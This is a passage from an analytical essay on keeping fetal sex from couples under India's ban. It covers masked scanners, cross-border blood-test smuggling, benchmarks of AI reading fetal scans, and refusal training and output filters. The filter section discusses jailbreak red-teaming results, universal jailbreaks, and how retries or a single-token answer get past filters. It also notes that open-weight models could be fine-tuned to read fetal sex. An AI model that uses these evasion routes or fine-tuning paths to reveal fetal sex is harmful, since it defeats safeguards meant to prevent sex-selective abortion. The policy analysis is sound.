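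A scanner that masked the genitals would come closer to replacing the doctor's silence, because the operator would not learn the sex. The Association of Healthcare Providers of India, which says it represents nearly 15,000 hospitals, has asked the leading ultrasound manufacturers to develop one. Its director general, Girdhar Gyani, told ThePrint (*Ultrasound that doesn’t reveal sex of foetus in the works*) that such machines would let trained technicians fill in for radiologists, of whom India has about one per 100,000 people. Many small towns and villages could then offer scans they cannot offer now.

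Borundiya, Navruzyan and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Masking Fetal Gender in Ultrasound Images*, built a program of this kind. They collected 1,011 pictures showing fetal genitals, mostly copied from parents' posts on two pregnancy forums, and drew a square around the genitals in each. They added 2,609 ordinary scan images from a published collection, showing parts such as the brain, abdomen and chest. They then trained several object-detection models, which learn to find and mark a particular kind of thing in a picture. The best model could cover the marked square as the scan ran.

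They tested this model on 543 images kept out of training. At its standard setting, it found about 86% of the genital regions, and 96% of the regions it marked were correct. A more sensitive setting gave an F1 score of 92%. The F1 score combines those two measures and is low if either is low. At the more sensitive setting, the model wrongly covered something about once in every 170 images.

Then they gave a specialist 100 test images that showed the genitals. After the program had processed the images, the specialist could identify the sex in five, all of which the program had failed to mask.

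Five in a hundred is a low failure rate for still pictures, but a real scan is a video. Even if a mask failed on only one frame in a hundred, ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second would contain about three uncovered frames, and an operator could go back and pause on one. To reduce this problem, Borundiya and colleagues kept the mask in place for a few frames whenever the picture had hardly changed. In four short sections of video, this cut missed frames by 85%.

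Their test was also easier than clinical use would be. The researchers had excluded blurred and small images, and they left images of the thigh bone out of the ordinary scans because some also showed the genitals. A mask is most likely to obstruct a routine measurement in that view, so the low rate of wrong masks is weak evidence of how often this would happen. They caution that their results are a demonstration and do not indicate how the system would perform in use.

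Borundiya and colleagues describe an earlier program by Lakra and colleagues that removed whole frames from the display. It used scans from 50 women and classified about 84% of frames correctly. Removing a frame also removes everything else in it, such as the thigh bone or the bladder.

Even a perfect mask would hide malformations of the genitals, and like the Act, it would need an exception for sex-linked diseases. Borundiya and colleagues would let an authorised medical practitioner see the unmasked image. That exception is sensible, but it means the mask would only reduce the number of people who know the fetus's sex and have to keep it secret.

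The hospitals would probably also need Parliament to change the law. Only registered clinics may buy equipment capable of detecting sex, and a masked scanner arguably still counts because it receives echoes from the whole fetus. A broker with a second-hand machine in a farmhouse also has no reason to install the mask.

### Portraits that leave out the genitals

The only AI block already on sale in India is in software that turns a grainy scan into a photograph-like portrait of the baby, which sellers call "8K". The software was trained on thousands of fetal scans to sharpen outlines and fill in missing detail. South First's *When ultrasounds go 8K, India’s sex-selection ban faces new test* (2026) reported that the central authorities had approved these systems because they enhance only the face, hands and upper body. India does not currently allow AI to interpret ultrasound scans for diagnosis.

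People in the field disagree about how secure this is. Bharadwaj KSS, whose company makes AI for X-rays and other scans, told South First that users cannot extract something a program "has not been designed to reveal". But he also said that a model trained on ordinary scans may technically be able to identify sex. In South First's view, the enhancers have this capability but do not use it.

The answer depends on how the seller built the limit. If the training pictures showed only faces and hands, the model had little chance to learn what fetal genitals look like. If they showed the whole body and the seller restricted only the output, the model may still contain that information. South First does not report any test that would settle this, such as trying to make an enhancer work on a part of the body it is supposed to exclude. Such an attempt might also produce a convincing picture of the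 wrong sex, since the software fills in detail that the scan did not capture.

The doctor still matters more than the software here. Mohammed Zeeshan Ali, a radiologist, said he makes sure that no printed image given to patients shows the genitals. If a clinic did hand over such an image, the limits on the enhancer would make no difference, because the couple could show the original scan to someone else.

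### Blood tests across a border

The cell-free DNA test reveals the sex of the fetus to the laboratory, whether or not anyone wants to know it. The laboratory can count how many DNA fragments in the mother's blood come from each chromosome. Slightly too many from chromosome 21 suggest Down's syndrome, while fragments of a Y chromosome suggest a boy. *Testing Sex*, a law review article by Rebouché, puts the accuracy for sex at close to 100%.

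Because of the ban on disclosure, an Indian laboratory that tests for Down's syndrome has to leave the fetus's sex out of its report. This hides the sex from the couple, but the laboratory still has the data, and any employee who can open the file could look it up.

A laboratory testing a pregnant woman's blood could remove the data that reveal fetal sex by having its software discard all Y chromosome fragments before producing any results. It would also have to discard X chromosome fragments, because a boy has one X and a girl has two, so a male fetus contributes slightly fewer of them. The test for Down's syndrome would still work. Families would lose the screening for disorders in which a child has too many or too few sex chromosomes, and those with a history of sex-linked disease would need a separate test. If the laboratory kept the blood, somebody could still test it again to find out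 the sex.

The couple can also send a second tube of blood elsewhere. Zhang reported in *Blood samples to identify sex of babies are being hidden in toys* that mainland China bans testing for fetal sex except on medical grounds, while Hong Kong allows it under guidelines. Some women legally travel to Hong Kong for the test, and others pay an agent to smuggle their blood there.

To stop this trade, China issued a circular telling officials to censor posts and search results that offered the service, clinics to supervise staff who draw blood from pregnant women, and border guards to look for samples. The circular, described in the South China Morning Post's *Beijing steps up crackdown on sex tests for unborn babies*, also promised rewards for whistleblowers.

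China's censorship is a stronger test of keyword blocking than anything India has tried, because the Chinese state has far more control over what people see online. The authorities promised a crackdown in 2015, but four years later dozens of agents were still openly advertising the service on the social network Weibo and on websites, according to an AFP investigation published by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). Nobody counted the agents before the crackdown, so it is not known whether it reduced their number.

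Border checks have caught some couriers. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that in February 2019 officials at Shenzhen stopped a 12-year-old girl with 142 vials of blood in her backpack. In a later case in Guangdong province, investigators found smuggling rings that had sent out more than 100,000 samples under clothing and in false-bottomed suitcases. Sixth Tone reported that women paid 2,000 to 3,000 yuan each and that the rings earned over 30 million yuan. The rings therefore earned about 300 yuan a sample, so most of the women's money probably went to other agents and to the laboratories. Blood samples are harder to stop at a border than pregnant women travelling in person, because the tubes are small and one courier can carry more than a hundred.

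Hong Kong's response again relies on licensed professionals. Its laws bar laboratory technologists from running diagnostic tests without a referral from a doctor or another specified professional, according to Lin's *2 Hong Kong labs linked to suspected cross-border smuggling of blood samples*. In January 2026, its Department of Health referred two laboratories to the technologists' professional board over suspected smuggling of blood samples (Department of Health, *Blood sample imports probed*, 2026). TVB News' *Authorities follow up on suspected illegal blood smuggling samples* (2026) reported that the two centres involved had never applied for clinic licences, although one claimed to be a registered clinic.

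### What it would take to remove the answer

In each of these systems the answer survives the block somewhere. Removing it would take a further step, and in most cases some patients would pay for it:

| System | Where the answer remains | How to remove it | What patients could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | On the web page, which people can still reach by other routes | Whoever hosts the page deletes it | Medical information, if the host deletes too much |
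| Masked scanner | In the echoes that the machine receives, and in any unmasked frames it saves | The machine discards that part of the signal before it displays or saves anything | Diagnosis of genital malformations and sex-linked diseases |
| "8K" enhancer | In the original scan, and perhaps in the model | The clinic does not save images of the genitals, and the seller trains the model without them | Very little, since parents want to see the face |
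| Laboratory report | In the DNA data and the leftover blood | The laboratory discards X and Y fragments and destroys the sample | Screening for sex-chromosome disorders and diagnosis of sex-linked diseases |

Removing the signal protects against a dishonest employee or a clever user better than hiding it does, because there is nothing left for them to find. Removal is also harder to reverse when a patient has a good reason to know. A scanner that masks the signal can have a password for authorised doctors, but if the scanner has discarded the signal, the patient would need another scan on a different machine.

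Removal also works only inside the system that does it, because the fetus can have another scan and the mother can give more blood. AI models have the same problem. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a developer might prefer to leave pictures of fetal genitals out of its training data. But Borundiya and colleagues found about a thousand usable pictures on two public websites, and anyone who wanted to teach the skill to an open-weight model could collect them again.

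## Capability tests: what models can read from a scan

The harm to patients from blocking AI models is justified only if the models can read a scan about as well as the professionals they would replace. Researchers have tested software for taking scans and for reading them, but they have seldom tested whether it can identify the sex of the fetus.

### How well trained people do

Human accuracy in judging fetal sex from scans rises steeply between the eleventh and thirteenth weeks of pregnancy. Borundiya and colleagues cite two older studies in which specialists judged sex from early scans. In *High sensitivity and specificity in fetal gender identification in the first trimester* (Svirsky, Sharabi-Nov and colleagues, 2023), two experienced sonographers (trained ultrasound operators) did the same for 113 women expecting twins. The researchers grouped the fetuses by length, which corresponds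 roughly to age.

| Study | Correct at about 11 weeks | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older study at 11–14 weeks | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| Older study of 496 patients | 72% | 92% | 98% |
| Svirsky and colleagues, twins | 54% | 88% | 92% |

Figures like these can overstate examiners' accuracy because they leave out fetuses whose sex the examiners could not determine. In the study of 496 patients, the obstetrician gave an answer for 441. In *The Morphology of the Genital Tubercle* (Munteanu, Cirstoiu and colleagues, 2026), three highly experienced examiners in Bucharest scanned 150 pregnancies and gave an answer for 119. Their answers were right 54% of the time in weeks 5 to 8, barely better than chance, 70% in weeks 9 to 11, and 87% in weeks 12 to 14. Across all 150 pregnancies, they named the right sex in 88.

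For a couple who want a son, overall accuracy matters less than how often the answer "girl" is wrong. The sonographers who scanned twins called 112 fetuses girls, and 28 of those, or one in four, were boys, although 80% of all their answers were right. The Bucharest examiners made slightly more mistakes with girls than with boys, so this bias is not universal. A cell-free DNA test did much better. In all 95 twin pregnancies where Svirsky and colleagues checked the result, it correctly showed whether there was at least one boy.

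The main difficulty for a trained reader is usually getting a picture that shows enough. Alfuraih, Almajem and Alsolai (2024), in *The Predictive Accuracy of Anogenital Distance and Genital Tubercle Angle*, predicted the sex of 312 fetuses of 11 to 13 weeks from measurements on saved scans and got 88 to 89% right. But about two in three of the records they searched at two Saudi hospitals did not include the view they needed. They also describe early studies of pregnancies past 30 weeks, in which examiners with older machines often could not see the genitals but were almost always right when they could. A couple with a few saved pictures from a routine early scan may therefore have nothing that a person or a program could use to tell the sex.

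### Programs built to tell the sex

Software can match a trained reader when it is given a good enough image. *PFP-LHCINCA* (Kaplan, Ekinci and colleagues, 2022) used scans of 671 women in the second trimester at a hospital in Turkey. For each woman, a radiologist located the fetus's genitals, captured one image of them and enlarged it, and an obstetrician checked the image. The researchers later confirmed each baby's sex from the birth certificate.

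Their program cut each picture into small squares and measured the edges and textures in them, which gave nearly 100,000 numbers per picture. It kept the 498 most useful numbers and classified each new picture by comparing it with the known pictures it most resembled. On an ordinary laptop, it got 99.1% of the 671 pictures right, missing about six. It did not need deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.

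That figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen the 498 measurements using all the pictures, including those they tested the program on. The radiologist had also made the program's task much easier by finding the genitals and zooming in. Kaplan and colleagues list two earlier attempts that used about 100 pictures or fewer. One reached 63%, and the other reached 90% for girls and 94% for boys.

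A model trained and tested on a larger, less tidy collection of images scored lower. Frisch and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to Determine Fetal Sex*, described their model as the first proof of concept, although Kaplan's team had published two years earlier. They used 19,212 images from a practice that does many scans to determine fetal sex. They took a model already trained on other pictures, trained it further on 11,769 of the images, and tested it on the other 7,443. It classified 88.27% of the test images correctly.

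The model had four possible answers: male, female, "unable to assess" and "text added". The 88% therefore includes correctly recognised unreadable images and images with added text, so it does not measure how well the model told boys from girls. Frisch and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC) for each answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The AUC was 0.98 for added text but only about 0.90 for each sex. The "unable to assess" answer could still be useful, because a model that gives it when it cannot determine the sex does less harm than one that guesses.

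Suppose the model could answer only "boy" or "girl" and was right for 88.27% of each sex. Without any sex selection, about 487 of 1,000 fetuses are girls and 513 are boys. The model would correctly label 430 of the girls "girl" and mislabel the other 57 "boy". It would also label 60 boys "girl", so about one in eight of its 490 "girl" answers would be wrong. If every couple wanted a son and aborted after a "girl" answer, they would abort 60 boys by mistake.

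In general, if a model is right for a share *a* of each sex and a share *g* of all fetuses are girls, the share of "girl" answers that are wrong is (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *g*) + *a* × *g*]. It falls quickly as accuracy rises:

| Accuracy for each sex | "Girl" answers per 1,000 fetuses | Boys among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.27% | 490 | 60 | 1 in 8 |
| 96.2% | 488 | 20 | 1 in 25 |
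| 99.1% | 487 | 5 | 1 in 100 |

The middle row shows the accuracy that a model with 88.27% accuracy on single pictures would reach if it classified three pictures of each fetus, took the majority answer, and its errors were independent. The true gain would be smaller because the errors would tend to occur together, since a leg or umbilical cord that hides the genitals in one picture often hides them in the next.

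An error rate of one in eight might deter a careful couple, but only if they knew about it, and some couples already pay agents for answers they cannot check. Websites and apps that offer to predict a baby's sex from an uploaded scan show that people are willing to supply such answers, but not that the answers are accurate. A seller who guesses is right about half the time, and can keep about half the fees even after refunding every customer who complains of a wrong guess.

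Khanmohammadi, Mirshafiee and colleagues (2021), in *Fetal Gender Identification using Machine and Deep Learning Algorithms on Phonocardiogram Signals*, trained models to predict fetal sex from heartbeat recordings instead of a scan. Other researchers had made the recordings by placing an electronic stethoscope on the mother's abdomen. The team divided recordings from 102 pregnancies into 1,000 seven-second pieces, removed noise, and trained many kinds of model. Their best combination of models scored 91% on pregnancies not used in training.

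If that result held up, controls on scanners would matter much less, because stethoscopes are cheap and nobody could sensibly restrict their sale. But 102 pregnancies are very few for comparing dozens of models, and the best model will score well partly by luck. Several individual models scored between 56% and 60%. Someone would need to repeat the test on a new group of women before the result deserved much weight.

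### General-purpose models on fetal scans

Building a special program takes labelled scans and some technical skill. Using a chat assistant that could already read a scan would require neither. *Fetal-Gauge* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, 2025) is the most thorough test of such models. It combines 13 public collections of fetal ultrasound into a set of 42,036 images with 93,451 multiple-choice questions, and tests 15 models that accept a picture together with text. Six of the models specialise in medicine, eight are general-purpose models with open weights, and the last is OpenAI's GPT-5.

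The questions cover five tasks: naming the cross-section of the body in the picture, deciding whether the picture meets the clinical standard for that view, working out which way the fetus is lying, choosing a diagnosis (normal, benign or malignant), and naming a structure inside a red box. None of the tasks involves identifying the sex of the fetus.

GPT-5 did best of the 15, with 55% correct overall. Most of the others did little better than guessing. Alasmawi and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the open-weight models on separate images from the benchmark. The change in Llama 3.2, a model with 11 billion weights from Meta, was dramatic:

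| Task | Guessing | GPT-5 | Llama before fine-tuning | Llama after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cross-section | 26% | 66% | 40% | 89% |
| Judge whether the view is acceptable | 47% | 62% | 55% | 67% |
| Tell which way the fetus is lying | 24% | 23% | 23% | 82% |
| Diagnose | 35% | 20% | 23% | 48% |
| Name the structure in the box | 25% | 58% | 31% | 85% |
| All questions | 26% | 55% | 33% | 85% |

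The last column shows results after seven passes through the training material, but the overall figure had already reached 81% after three. The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The orientation task is the most informative for the ban. Before fine-tuning, no model did meaningfully better than guessing at which way the fetus was lying, but Llama scored 82% afterward. A low score before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model will stay harmless, which also matters for attempts to remove a skill. Anyone who fine-tuned a model to tell the sex could publish the new weights, and others could then use them without training scans or expertise of their own.

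Fine-tuning does not always work so well. Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 24% to 52% after five passes and then fell to 43% after ten. Llama also had about 72,000 questions outside the test set to learn from, whereas Borundiya and colleagues found only about a thousand pictures of fetal genitals on public forums. A thousand may still be enough, because telling two sexes apart in a clear picture is a narrower job than the five tasks together, and Kaplan's much simpler program needed fewer examples.

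The 85% may also overstate how well Llama would do in an unfamiliar clinic, because most test images came from the same collections as the training images, with the same machines and scanning habits. Alasmawi and colleagues did keep each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, and they reserved some small collections entirely for testing. GPT-5's 55%, by contrast, may understate how well it would do on real scans. Nearly half the images show phantoms, the dummies on which sonographers practise, and the models that had not been fine-tuned generally did worse on those than on real fetuses.

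*Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also found the same advantage for specialised training. The team collected 1.19 million images and the accompanying reports from 20,566 patients at 12 medical centres. They trained a model, FetalMind, to examine many views of one fetus together, as an obstetrician does, and to write a report.

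The version of FetalMind with 7 billion weights scored 81.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5 and 71.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. InternVL3, a general-purpose model with 1 billion weights, small enough to run on a good phone, scored 46.2% as released and 78.2% after fine-tuning.

These percentages overstate how good all the models are. Before fine-tuning, InternVL3 scored 46.2% although it got essentially no clinical findings right. On the stricter F1 score for clinical findings, GPT-5 got 15% and FetalMind 31%. But diagnosing one of more than 300 fetal conditions is much harder than telling the sex from a clear picture, so a model that fails at diagnosis may still be able to determine sex.

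The wording of a question can also matter. In *Benchmarking Vision LLMs in fetal ultrasound interpretation*, ELsharif, Alzubaidi and colleagues showed nine fetal images to six chat models. Three sonographers rated the answers on five criteria, each worth up to five points. Questions that experts had written for each image produced much better answers than standard questions. With the expert questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a median score of 19 out of 25 and ChatGPT-4o had 18. Nine images are too few to rank the models, and these two are now old. But the result suggests that a broker who knew what to ask could get more out of a model than a couple would.

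No one seems to have published a test of whether a general-purpose chat model can tell the sex of a fetus from a scan, or Fetal-Gauge scores for models released in 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and developers have replaced it several times since. It could already name 58% of the boxed structures with no special training, so it would be rash to assume that its successors cannot recognise genitals in a clear picture.

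A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers in a country where disclosure is legal could take several hundred scans from different weeks of pregnancy, with the sex confirmed at birth, and ask the leading models to identify the sex in each one. They would have to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to identify the sex. They should also include pictures that do not show the genitals, to find out how often a model names a sex anyway.

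### Taking the picture without training

Software that reads scans is of limited use to a family if only a trained operator can produce the scan. Researchers are trying to remove that requirement too, so that more women can get scans. According to Google's *Expanding access to ultrasound with AI*, up to half of pregnant women in poor areas have no ultrasound scan, largely because trained staff are scarce. Probes have also become cheaper, and some plug into a phone.

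The usual method is the blind sweep. The operator moves the probe across the woman's abdomen along a few set lines, without looking for anything on the screen, and software interprets the resulting video. *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* describes an early Google version of this software, which estimates the age of the fetus and detects whether it is lying the wrong way for birth. The novice operators had eight hours of training. The software ran on a phone without an internet connection, so no company would need to receive the scan.

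Novices with such tools estimate gestational age about as well as professionals. In a trial with 400 women, listed by the UNC School of Medicine, novices with one day of training used a cheap, battery-powered probe with built-in AI. Between weeks 14 and 27, their estimates were wrong by 3.2 days on average, compared with 3.0 days for expert sonographers (Health Imaging's *1 day of training with AI makes novice sonographers as accurate*).

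Google researchers then tested whether the method worked in new places. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports their study of 385 women in Chicago and Nairobi, published in July 2026. Five operators with no previous ultrasound experience did the scans. The software's average error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 for the standard clinical assessment.

Training still improved the quality of the pictures. The software rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago, where the operators had a handout, spoken instructions and a brief demonstration, and 1.8% in Nairobi, where they had six hours of practical training. Even a 7.9% rejection rate is low enough for a broker's purposes. In October 2026, Google presented the work to the public as a way to get more people the prenatal scans they need (Lanquist, 2026, in *Ask a Scientist*).

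Estimating age with this method is much easier than determining sex, however. A fetus's age affects the size of almost everything in the picture, so most frames contain some evidence of it. The evidence of sex is in one small area, which a sweep may miss or show at an unusable angle. Experienced examiners in Bucharest could not determine sex in 31 of 150 early pregnancies, even though they were looking for it. But a sweep produces a lot of video, and later in pregnancy a single clear frame could be enough. None of these studies tested sex determination, so it is not known how often a novice's sweep would contain such a frame.

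*Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* (Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applied software to untargeted sweeps in the weeks when sonographers are only beginning to be able to tell the sex. Learning the sex that early would give a couple more time to arrange an abortion, but the answer would also be the least reliable.

An untrained person could also try to get a picture by asking a chat model how to use the probe. Evidence from another field suggests that this advice may not help much, as written instructions are often a poor substitute for hands-on practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

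The trial is weaker evidence about ultrasound than about laboratory work, which involves many steps that can each go wrong. A blind sweep is deliberately simple, and the software does the difficult part itself instead of explaining it to the operator. The models tested are also more than a year old. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that access to a knowledgeable model makes a novice skilled. The machines that make sweeps easy were designed and tested for that purpose, and a broker with an old second-hand scanner would not have that help.

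### Scans that do not show the genitals

If software could infer a fetus's sex from parts of the body other than the genitals, masking the genitals or releasing only pictures of other parts would no longer keep the sex from couples.

Software can already find information in fetal scans that people do not look for. In *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, Benson, Walton and colleagues trained a model on over two million images from 78,531 pregnancies in Australia, India and the UK. The model estimates gestational age from an image of any part of the fetus, taken from any angle. At 14 to 18 weeks its average error was 1.7 days, significantly lower than that of the usual method, which relies on measuring particular parts of the body.

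Fetal boys and girls differ outside the genitals, but only slightly in the volume inside the skull, the measure with the best data. *Automated Segmentation of Fetal Intracranial Volume in Three‐Dimensional Ultrasound Using Deep Learning* (de Zwarte, Teeuw and colleagues, 2024) reports this volume for 1,762 Dutch children before birth. At about 20 weeks, the average was 81.7 millilitres for boys and 80.8 for girls. At 30 weeks, it was 257.0 and 245.1.

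The researchers did not try to predict sex from these volumes. A calculation from their significance tests, allowing for the age of the fetus, gives an accuracy of only about 60% at either stage for guesses based on head volume alone. That is too close to chance to be useful to a couple. But a model given the whole image could combine many small differences in shape that a single volume measurement doesn't capture.

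Models can identify sex from scans of people after birth. *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain* reports a model that told boys from girls with 89.6% accuracy using MRI scans of their brains. Accuracy was still 87.3% when the researchers compared boys and girls with heads of the same size, so the model was not relying only on head size. *Prediction of age and sex from paranasal sinus images* reports 98.0% accuracy using images of the sinuses, the hollow spaces in the face. The same study reports an AUC of 0.939, which is lower than that accuracy should allow, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

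These results do not carry over directly to the fetus. Children and adults have had years of growth in which sex differences could develop, and magnetic resonance scans are much sharper than ultrasound. At 20 weeks, the differences may not be large enough to show on a scan.

Researchers could settle the question by training a model like Benson's to predict sex instead of age, after cutting the genitals out of every image. They would need birth records for the Indian pregnancies, since clinics there may not write the sex down. If accuracy stayed near 50%, clinics could go on giving families pictures of the face or heart. If it approached 90%, keeping the sex secret would require clinics to withhold every picture, including those a woman might want to show another doctor.

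## Experiments on refusal training and output filters

A developer whose model can tell the sex of a fetus from a scan can still try to keep the answer from Indian couples through refusal training or an output filter. Both methods leave the model able to answer, so the important measure is how often couples still learn the sex.

### How a model learns to refuse

Before refusal training, a model has learned to predict what comes next in its training data, and it will attempt almost any request. Developers usually change this in stages:

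1. They write down which requests the model should decline.
2. They collect examples of requests together with the responses they want, and fine-tune the model on them. A scan with the question "boy or girl?" would come with a short refusal, and the same scan with a question about the placenta would come with an answer.
3. They let the model produce several responses to new requests. People or another model score each response against the written rules, and further training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

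Refusal training needs harmless examples as much as forbidden ones, because a model trained only to refuse questions about fetal scans would probably also refuse to locate the placenta.

Refusal training changes how likely a model is to answer but leaves the underlying skill largely intact. Good evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government tests on more than 30 leading AI systems. When the institute's experts got past a model's safeguards, its answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

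### How a filter works

With a filter, a forbidden answer has to get past a separate program as well as the model's training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described how they built a filter at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The team began with a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they called a constitution. It permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, and forbade purifying restricted chemicals. A model with no refusal training then wrote thousands of requests on both kinds of topic, along with answers. The team reworded these examples, translated them into other languages, and added simulated attacks and ordinary harmless requests. They then fine-tuned two language models on the collection to tell forbidden material from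 permitted.

One of these models checks the user's request before the main model answers, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second model estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

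A short constitution for fetal scans could permit questions about the fetus's age, position, heart and placenta, and forbid any statement of its sex or description of its genitals. The check on the answer would be useful because a couple might ask the model to label everything in the picture. That request doesn't mention sex and would look innocent, but the check could catch the word "penis" in the answer.

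### How well the filters held

Testers try to defeat such systems with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions its developer wanted it to decline. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their filters, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying (plausibly about 3,200 to 7,400). They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

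That version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then built a less strict one for chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it, using jailbreak attempts that were not in the filters' training data. With the filters, the system refused more than 95% of these attempts. Without them, the model's own refusal training stopped only 14%. The attempts were written to defeat refusals, so the model would have declined a much larger share of plainly worded requests. The filters raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

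Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. Their filter judges each answer together with the request that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. They also added a probe, a very small program that reads the numbers the main model computes anyway as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run and checks everything. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system then combines the two scores:

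final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The team paid people to attack four versions. They counted a breach as serious if a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Version | Serious breaches | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
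| Older pair of filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, filter if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last column compares the filters' costs with each other, not with the cost of running the model. If the older pair cost about as much as the filters that Sharma and colleagues tested, the newest version would add less than 1% to the model's running cost. Cost would then no longer be a strong reason for a developer not to filter.

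The gain in security is less certain than the saving. At the older filters' breach rate, testers would be expected to find about four serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the newest version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But with substantial effort, experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version that puts a small filter first.

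Anthropic staff wrote both papers about their own product. The UK institute's results are less encouraging, partly because its testers are specialists and partly because it tested systems from many developers. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, in a report covering models released up to October 2025. But some safeguards had improved a great deal. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards on biological weapons rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

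However, biological weapons are one of the subjects on which developers' defences are strongest. The institute often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects, and some requests needed no jailbreak. It attributes the differences mainly to the effort each company put into its defences, and found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Developers would therefore have to build safeguards for fetal scans deliberately, because neither a more capable model nor a weapons filter would provide them.

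### One word is enough

Stopping a model from revealing fetal sex is in some respects harder than stopping it from helping someone make a weapon. Making a weapon requires long, accurate answers to many questions, which is why researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, but a couple who want to know the sex of a fetus need only one word. A system that answered two out of ten prohibited questions would meet the researchers' standard, but if both answers were "girl", each would be a disclosure that the PCPNDT Act was meant to prevent.

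In the first test, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a fault had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. That is roughly a paragraph of laboratory instructions, whereas about one token is enough to tell a couple the sex of their fetus. A filter for scans would therefore have to hold back the whole answer until it had finished checking, which is easy to do when answers are short.

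Couples can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. A couple would have the same chance if they asked twenty randomly chosen clinics and 95% of clinics obeyed the law. Real attempts are not independent, since the same question about the same picture will usually get the same refusal, and a developer can suspend the account of a couple who keep asking. But twenty attempts take minutes, and the couple don't have to reveal themselves to twenty strangers.

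Whether the system refuses must not depend on the sex of the fetus. If a filter recognised the answer "boy" slightly more reliably than "girl", a refusal would hint at a boy, much as the colour of a doctor's pen revealed the sex to the woman in Uttar Pradesh. Blocking the request before the model produces an answer would avoid this.

The problem is easier in other respects. Most couples lack the skill and patience of a paid tester. Fetal scans also look distinctive, so a filter should recognise them easily. The greater danger is probably a broker or app seller who finds a method that works and charges many couples to use it.

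The low rates of wrongful refusal are harder to carry over to fetal scans. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refused 0.05% of traffic, but nearly all of that traffic had nothing to do with weapons. If one request in 100,000 concerned a fetal scan, a filter could refuse every one of them and add only 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate. Developers would therefore have to measure refusals of lawful questions about scans separately. There is reason to expect a higher rate among these questions, since the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific questions than the larger filters did. The UK institute also suggests that subjects with fewer innocent uses are easier to defend without harming those uses, and asking whether a baby is a boy or a girl is nearly always innocent.

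### Rules for countries that disagree

Almost nobody in any country has a lawful reason to ask for help with a nerve agent. But asking for the sex of a fetus from a scan is lawful in Spain and forbidden in India, and nothing in the scan shows where the mother is. The harm also comes later, when a couple decide what to do with a correct answer, so a filter can't detect it from the answer itself.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, included a general rule that they work within "applicable local law for local deployments of models". The legal limits might depend on where the user and the business deploying the model were. OpenAI could set such limits itself, and neither the business nor the user could override them. If a local law made the model leave something out, the model had to say what kind of information was missing and why, without revealing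 it. The model would therefore be more candid with an Indian couple than a doctor who pretends not to have noticed the sex of the fetus, because it would tell them that the law forbids disclosing it.

Other parts of the same document could lead a model to answer. The document told the model to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous. It also let the model analyse or classify sensitive material that users supplied, because they already had the material and the extra risk was small. That reasoning does not fit a fetal scan, where the couple have the picture and lack only the interpretation. The permission did not override OpenAI's other rules, including the one on the law, but a model would have to know that the PCPNDT Act applied. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably disagree about that too, since it is debatable whether the Act covers software that reads an existing scan.

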